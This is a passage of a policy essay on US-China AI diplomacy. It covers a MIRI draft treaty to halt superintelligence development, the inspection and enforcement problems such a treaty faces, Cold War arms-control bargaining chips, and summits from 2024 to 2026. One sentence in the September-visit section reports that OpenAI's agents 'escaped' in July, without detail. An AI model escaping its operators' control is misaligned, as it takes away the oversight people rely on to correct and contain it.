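5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it.

Washington and Beijing have begun steps like the first two. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* in September that the two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

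Researchers are further ahead. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) bring together Chinese and Western scholars to study what the two countries could check. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) imagines governments combining such tools after a "warning shot", an AI incident that frightens them into acting.

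The MIRI researchers concede that their treaty would have drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. The United States would also give up its lead, because American companies could still run their existing models but could no longer use their extra chips and money to build better ones. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thought the danger much smaller, or expected a short pause to be enough, would want an agreement with fewer drawbacks.

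### Secrets that inspection would reveal

Countries often reject arms control because inspectors would see too much. Inspectors need to see enough to tell whether a country is cheating, but they may also learn something that threatens its security, and the country may prefer to pay for an arms race instead. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

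Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difficulty of checking an agreement without exposing secrets depends on the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when its military and civilian uses look alike, and they come across more secrets when it is widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Ordinary AI has both problems, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect arms control to work for AI in general.

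They are more hopeful about checking an agreement on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. A country could also keep its military AI in separate buildings, so that inspections would not expose it. But the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI, and they use what they learn from one model to build the next. An inspector looking for a superintelligence project would therefore have to examine some of the most valuable commercial secrets in the world.

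AI Frontiers replies that rivals can get these secrets anyway, through job moves, published research and spying. But a resident inspector could read nearly everything a laboratory has, while a spy usually gets only part of it. China would gain more from inspections than the United States, because American laboratories are ahead. If the agreement later collapsed, China would resume the race closer to the United States than before. Chatham House found that China has its own objections to opening its laboratories.

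A secure chip meter would reveal much less, since it could report how much training a company had done without showing how the company did it. But governments that want an agreement before the 2030s can't wait for such a meter, so they would have to accept more intrusive inspections or less certainty.

### Nuclear and chemical inspection

Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that AI inspectors lack. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and making them into bombs takes large, specialised plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear sites with the help of about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. A data centre, by contrast, can switch from permitted to forbidden work without looking any different. AI inspectors have a comparable advantage in the chip supply chain, because few factories make the best chips.

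Missiles were easier to inspect than AI models because they are large and countable. The START treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor certain factories from outside by checking any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, sometimes with X-rays. This wouldn't work at a data centre, because a company can send an AI model out through a cable.

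Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because ordinary industry uses some of the same ingredients. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 weapons factories and verifiably destroyed most of them. They must also control listed chemicals at private companies, and any member can request an inspection of any site in another member country. Inspectors can test a sample for a banned substance, but AI inspectors have no equivalent test, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

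Inspection has not stopped every determined country. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Negotiators have sometimes left out what they couldn't check. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly begin with clusters of more than 10,000 H100 chips and leave smaller ones for later, though this would give anyone who wanted to cheat time to split their chips into smaller clusters.

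### Enforcement against a great power

Under the MIRI draft, an accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could hack the forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

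These penalties might deter a small country, but China or the United States could veto the council's findings, and bombing either could start a nuclear war. A country under attack might also ignore its promise not to retaliate. Leaving the treaty would be almost as hard to punish. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters before leaving. But North Korea kept its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions, and the United States and China are far harder to coerce.

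The most credible penalty is that the other great power will start racing again. In a trust dilemma this can be enough, because a country has little to gain by cheating if it expects its rival to find out soon. But a country that openly left the treaty would still have its data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the limit on training in about three hours, although building superintelligence would take much longer.

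The MIRI researchers suggest several ways to make a sudden exit from an agreement harder. Each country could install switches in its data centres that let the other shut them down. Chips could be designed to need regular permission from several governments to keep working. Or both countries could put important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if either side left the agreement.

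A remote off switch for enforcing an agreement would also let China shut down American AI during a dispute over Taiwan, or let the United States shut down Chinese AI. Ansari expects many states to reject remote controls that give others this power, and secure versions are years away. AI Frontiers relies instead on export controls and covert sabotage to slow a country that refuses inspection. Neither requires a treaty, but export controls work slowly, and sabotage could provoke the conflict that the treaty was meant to prevent.

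### Whether cheaper training would make limits obsolete

Better algorithms let a laboratory reach the same level of capability with less compute. The MIRI researchers cite a 2024 study that found the compute needed was falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that first took 100,000 H100s to train would take 10,000 about two years later, and 1,000 about two years after that. By then, a project that once needed a conspicuous site could run at one with a cooling system like a hotel's.

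The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is probably already looser than intended, because the researchers chose it with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate, a training run of that size in December 2026 would match one that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, roughly what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. To stay as strict as it was, the limit would have to fall to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Governments could keep lowering it, but inspectors would have more sites to check each year and would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

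This is why the draft restricts research. If governments could slow the improvement so that the compute needed fell by a third each year instead of by two-thirds, the drop from 100,000 H100s to 1,000 would take about 11 years instead of four. The researchers estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Interviewing these people and checking where they work might reveal a secret project.

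Research is still the hardest activity to police. A few people with ordinary computers can develop a new idea, and a single idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. AI agents make the problem worse, because a laboratory could use thousands of copies of a model in place of researchers whom inspectors know by name. Agents may also make algorithms improve faster than the 2024 study found.

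Ansari warns that secure chip meters may take so long to spread that chipmaking will no longer be concentrated enough for governments to control. The MIRI researchers are more optimistic and think that once the technology is developed, governments could add it to existing chips within one or two years if they already know where the chips are. Governments therefore have a reason to start tracking chips now, even if they are years away from agreeing on a limit.

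## What leads have bought in past negotiations

Governments have tried to bargain with a technological lead since the United States built the atomic bomb. To judge how well this has worked, we need to know what the leader offered, what it got in return, and whether it could have got the same thing without the lead. We know how the Cold War cases ended. The AI cases are more relevant but very recent, and the two governments involved describe some of them differently.

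### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a much clearer lead than any country has in AI. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped this would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with when foreign ministers met in London in September 1945 to discuss peace terms. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and made no important concessions, and the conference ended without an agreement.

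In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, who represented it at the UN, proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mines. The UN would punish countries that broke the rules, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working.

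The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, before working out controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

Baruch asked the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, only the Americans would have known how to build more. The Soviets feared permanent second place, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to have the same fear about an AI slowdown.

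A more generous plan might also have failed, because Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the Americans proposed. He ordered an all-out bomb programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. It is hard to name a major concession that the American nuclear monopoly secured, and the monopoly gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to catch up.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American appeal to limit defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow. It agreed to negotiate in June 1968, days after the US Senate voted to fund an American system. In 1969 the Senate narrowly approved a revised version, Safeguard, after the Nixon administration argued that it would give American negotiators something to trade.

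The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. The Soviet Union had wanted a treaty on defences alone. The United States refused to sign one without limits on offensive weapons, and got a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Only the Soviet Union was still adding launchers, so the freeze did little to constrain the United States.

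Safeguard is one of the best Cold War examples of a successful bargaining chip, though it was not the only reason for the treaty. Both governments had realised that an attacker could overwhelm a defence by adding warheads, probably at lower cost. The Soviet Union also had a system to limit, so the treaty was closer to a trade between equals than a concession by a follower to a leader. The United States also gave up something it may not have wanted much. It finished only one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

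The same negotiations left out a technology in which the United States was ahead. In 1968 it had begun testing missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. In 1970 it proposed banning their testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that it knew Moscow disliked. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. Each proposal suited the country that made it, because the Americans had already tested the missiles and the Soviets had not.

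The United States deployed the new missiles later that year. The Soviet Union followed about five years later, and because its missiles were bigger, they could carry more warheads. In the late 1970s, strategists in the United States worried that these could destroy American land-based missiles in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world full of such missiles would be like.

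### A bargaining chip the Pentagon kept

In 1973, when the Pentagon was losing interest in a new long-range cruise missile, Kissinger urged it to keep the programme as something to trade in the next round of talks. The missile turned out to be cheap and accurate, and the armed forces came to want it. In early 1976, Kissinger worked out a compromise with Moscow that would have restricted cruise missiles, but the Pentagon opposed it. President Ford, who was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, abandoned the compromise.

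A weapons programme gives some people a reason to defend it, and frontier AI does this for many more people. By the time Washington wanted to trade away an AI capability, companies would be selling it, investors would be relying on the revenue, and the armed forces might be using it.

One version of the cruise missile did eventually help win a concession. In 1979 NATO decided to station 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 ballistic missiles in Europe, and offered to limit them if the Soviet Union agreed to limits on its own new SS-20 missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first NATO missiles arrived in 1983, but came back in 1985. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, though the United States kept its cruise missiles on ships and bombers. NATO had made its threat believable by carrying it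 out, and its offer believable by making it publicly from the start. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons.

### Star Wars at Reykjavik

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to stop nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Critics called it "Star Wars". The United States had a lead in developing this technology, which did not yet exist.

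When Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons, and the two then discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

Reagan had also offered to share the finished defence with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. An American promise to share superintelligence with China would meet the same objection as long as Washington refused to sell China its best chips.

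Reagan's admirers say that fear of SDI made Gorbachev negotiate, and it may have helped, since he repeatedly asked for limits on it. But Soviet scientists had told him that cheap countermeasures could defeat it, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles include SDI. The two countries signed that treaty in December and agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons in 1991, and the United States never built the missile defence. The attempt to trade SDI delayed agreements that both sides later reached without such a trade.

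### The Geneva talks of 2024

Before the first official talks on AI, President Xi was already asking for relief from export controls in exchange for better relations. He pressed President Biden to lift controls on sensitive equipment when they met in November 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts to the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to unnamed people familiar with the talks, cited in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a more positive account, in which the two sides held "in-depth, professional, and constructive exchanges" on the risks of AI and how to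 govern it.

If the first account is right, China was using the talks themselves as a bargaining chip. The United States wanted to discuss safety, so China tried to get a concession in return, and the American lead gave it something to ask for. A leader that is visibly worried about the technology can be in a weaker bargaining position than its rival. China has used talks this way before. In 2022 it broke off climate discussions because Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

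Washington did not relax its chip controls, and they were still in place six months later when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China was therefore willing to make at least one promise about AI without getting access to chips in return, though the promise probably did not stop either country from doing anything it wanted to do. A second round of talks never took place. Fudan University says it was never put on the agenda after President Trump returned to office in 2025.

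### Chips for rare earths

The clearest exchange of AI technology for a concession came in 2025, when the United States mostly regained access to rare earths and magnets that it had recently lost. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Washington soon stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls, and then restricted sales of chip design software. In July it allowed both again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets.

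The bargaining chip worked in that Washington had something Beijing wanted. But American factories could buy the magnets freely before April, and China still kept its licensing system. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, citing security risks.

The two governments went through a similar cycle in the autumn. China announced much wider rare earth controls in October, then suspended them for a year when Trump and Xi met on the 30th. According to The Star's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (2025), China also resumed buying American soybeans, and the United States lowered its tariffs by ten percentage points. China would also end its investigations of American chip companies, according to an American fact sheet reproduced by Tracking People's Daily. In return for the rare earth suspension, the United States suspended for a year a new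 rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the deal a de-escalation of measures that both countries had taken since Trump returned to office. Each had introduced new restrictions, then eased them in return for relief from the other's. The deal did not mention China's industrial policies or excess factory capacity, which Trump had cited to justify his tariffs.

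### The chips China did not buy

In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China. Rules issued in January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and gave the US government a share of the revenue, which The Next Web puts at 25%. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. Late that month, Fudan University reported that Nvidia had not delivered any.

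American and Chinese explanations differ on why China declined H200 chips it could have used. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". The Fudan researchers blamed the American conditions, which raised fears of tampering and would have meant accepting Washington's authority over China's supply chain. Both explanations could be true. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200, and he thought China was probably many years behind in making its own.

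Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney explains that this kind of leverage wears out because each time one country uses it, the other has more reason to end its dependency. Chinese designs made up more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from over 20% to about 5%. China's leverage over rare earths weakens in the same way, since every Chinese restriction makes a mine in Australia or America look like a better investment.

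A government gets the most bargaining power from a restriction of this sort by threatening to impose it and then not doing so. That is difficult when the restriction also serves another purpose. The United States restricts chip exports mainly to slow China's AI development, so it cannot simply hold the restrictions back as a threat.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, his government argued publicly that the US lead in AI was a bargaining chip. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He said the lead was also why China was interested in guardrails, and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance".

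The United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had not issued a similar statement. Bessent wanted the talks to produce a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Such a protocol would leave both governments free to carry on as before.

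The timing gives Bessent's explanation some support. China reportedly refused to discuss safety in 2024 but agreed to talk in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. By then, Chinese state media had acknowledged the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities".

But China had been calling for international cooperation on AI since soon after ChatGPT appeared, and Trump and Xi had already agreed to "work together" on it in October 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos. The official talks had lapsed under Trump, so Washington had to change its mind too. Mythos seems to have helped with that, since a lead can bring about talks by frightening the government that has it. The administration had mostly left AI companies alone, but it was now considering whether to vet new models before release.

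Chips played little visible part in the agreement. Trump's trade representative said that export controls were "not a major topic", and Trump first said the subject hadn't come up, then said it had. News of the H200 approvals came out during the visit, possibly as a gesture to the hosts, but China did not change its rare earth controls in response. The Next Web wrote that the two subjects, though part of the same negotiations, "did not move together in Beijing".

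In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials expected another benefit from the talks, insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn about American weaknesses in the same way. Some Chinese experts worry that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets.

### Washington cuts off two American models

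On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Goldstein reports that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, and Lawfare reports that it restored them on 1 July.

Washington asked no foreign government for anything in return, so this was not a negotiation. It still matters for later negotiations because it showed how quickly the United States can take its best AI away. Washington already has the kind of off switch that Barbados' prime minister wants for countries that buy AI.

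The order covered citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. After June, a threat to withhold AI is more believable but an American promise to keep supplying it is less believable, and leverage over a customer depends on both. A German hospital or a Japanese bank that has built its systems around an American model now has to plan for losing it over a weekend. It might keep a Chinese or European open-weight model in reserve, which would weaken the next American threat. Winter-Levy's strategy of leverage would then win fewer concessions.

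### The September state visit

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, produced the most concrete agreement on AI between China and the United States so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

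The two governments had held a first session on AI just before the visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it took place within their trade talks. China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it in New York. The people bargaining over AI were therefore also bargaining over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, and either side could have traded a concession in one area for one in another.

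Each country gave up almost nothing on AI. Neither agreed to limit a model, accept an inspection or change its export rules. Both had reason to want an incident channel after OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and a warning from the other side is useful whichever country is ahead.

The visit brought modest gains in other areas. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal. The White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" almost a year after China suspended its newest controls. If the AI lead gave Washington much power over Beijing, the rare earth dispute would have been an obvious place to use it.

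Like Reagan with SDI, Trump valued the lead too highly to trade it for a bigger agreement. During the visit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. He may also have been speaking to American voters, since the new dialogue with China continued.

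### China restricts its own AI

China has started to build similar leverage in AI itself. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but it had written its early code in Beijing and Wuhan. Chinese officials decided that the technology could not be exported without their permission.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites and apps or technology that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

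These exemptions limit how much China could demand. It cannot take back the open-weight models that foreign companies have already downloaded. It could only threaten to withhold future ones, and withholding them would make Chinese AI less attractive abroad. Rare earths still give China much stronger leverage, because magnet factories use them up and have to buy more.

### What happened in November

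In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, keep humans in command of the technology and warn each other about serious incidents. Chinese expectations were more detailed. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, said the November exchange should define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents a country had to report, how quickly, and what would follow if it did not. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

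Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or describe this as an agreement.

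Neither government seems to have reported a separate session of the dialogue in November. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on the 24th, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month and discussed what it should cover next. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. The governments have not published a definition of a major risk, reporting deadlines or common tests.

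The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, which closes one of the largest gaps in the earlier rules. In 2024 China reportedly made removing chip controls a condition of talking about safety, but in 2026 it kept talking even as the controls got stricter.

### Other explanations for the agreements

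Progress in the meetings so far has not matched changes in Washington's chip controls. If Washington were getting agreements on AI in exchange for chips, we would expect progress when it relaxed the controls and a setback when it tightened them.

| Meeting | Result on AI | American chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | In force |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans to control nuclear decisions | In force |
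| Beijing, May 2026 | Official talks to resume | Eased for the H200 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | No change among the summit's results |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to be involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Tightened three days earlier |

Beall and Anthropic could answer that the pressure is working, and that China dropped its condition because it had fallen further behind and could not risk waiting any longer. The order of events fits this explanation, but it would also fit if Chinese leaders had become more worried about AI, or had given up on getting the chips and decided to take what else was available. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on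 China in the 19th century. If so, the lead may be making China less willing to accept anything that would bind it, and its willingness to talk is weak evidence of what it would sign.

Trade and Taiwan make it harder to tell what a lead gained in these cases. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Trump also wanted China to buy more from American farmers after his party's losses in the midterm elections, and Xi, who was hosting a regional summit, wanted to show that relations were stable. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thinks both sides may want easy agreements to build trust. Both a soybean purchase and a promise about military AI that nobody has to check are easy agreements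 of this kind.

Countries have also made agreements like these when neither side had a lead. In 1971, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain accidents involving nuclear weapons. They had set up their first hotline in 1963, when the United States was far ahead. The American lead seems to have made little difference, because both sides feared an unintended war.

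There are too few AI cases to show which of these explanations is right. The table has only five meetings, and the same Chinese leader took part in four of them. The United States did not openly offer at any of the five to slow its AI development in exchange for something. Nobody has really tried the largest trade that supporters of using a lead as a bargaining chip have in mind.

The Cold War suggests that timing could be the biggest obstacle to trading an AI lead for an agreement. The ABM Treaty came about four years after the two sides agreed to negotiate, and the 1987 missile treaty came eight years after NATO's offer, but those leads also lasted for years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, and six months later their officials had not announced what counted as an incident. The American lead is about six months, so by the time the two countries settle the details,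 China may already have models as good as those that gave the United States its leverage.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. If the United States made a specific offer on chips or the pace of AI development, and China in return made a commitment that outsiders could check, it would be the first clear case of a country using its AI lead to obtain restraint from a rival.
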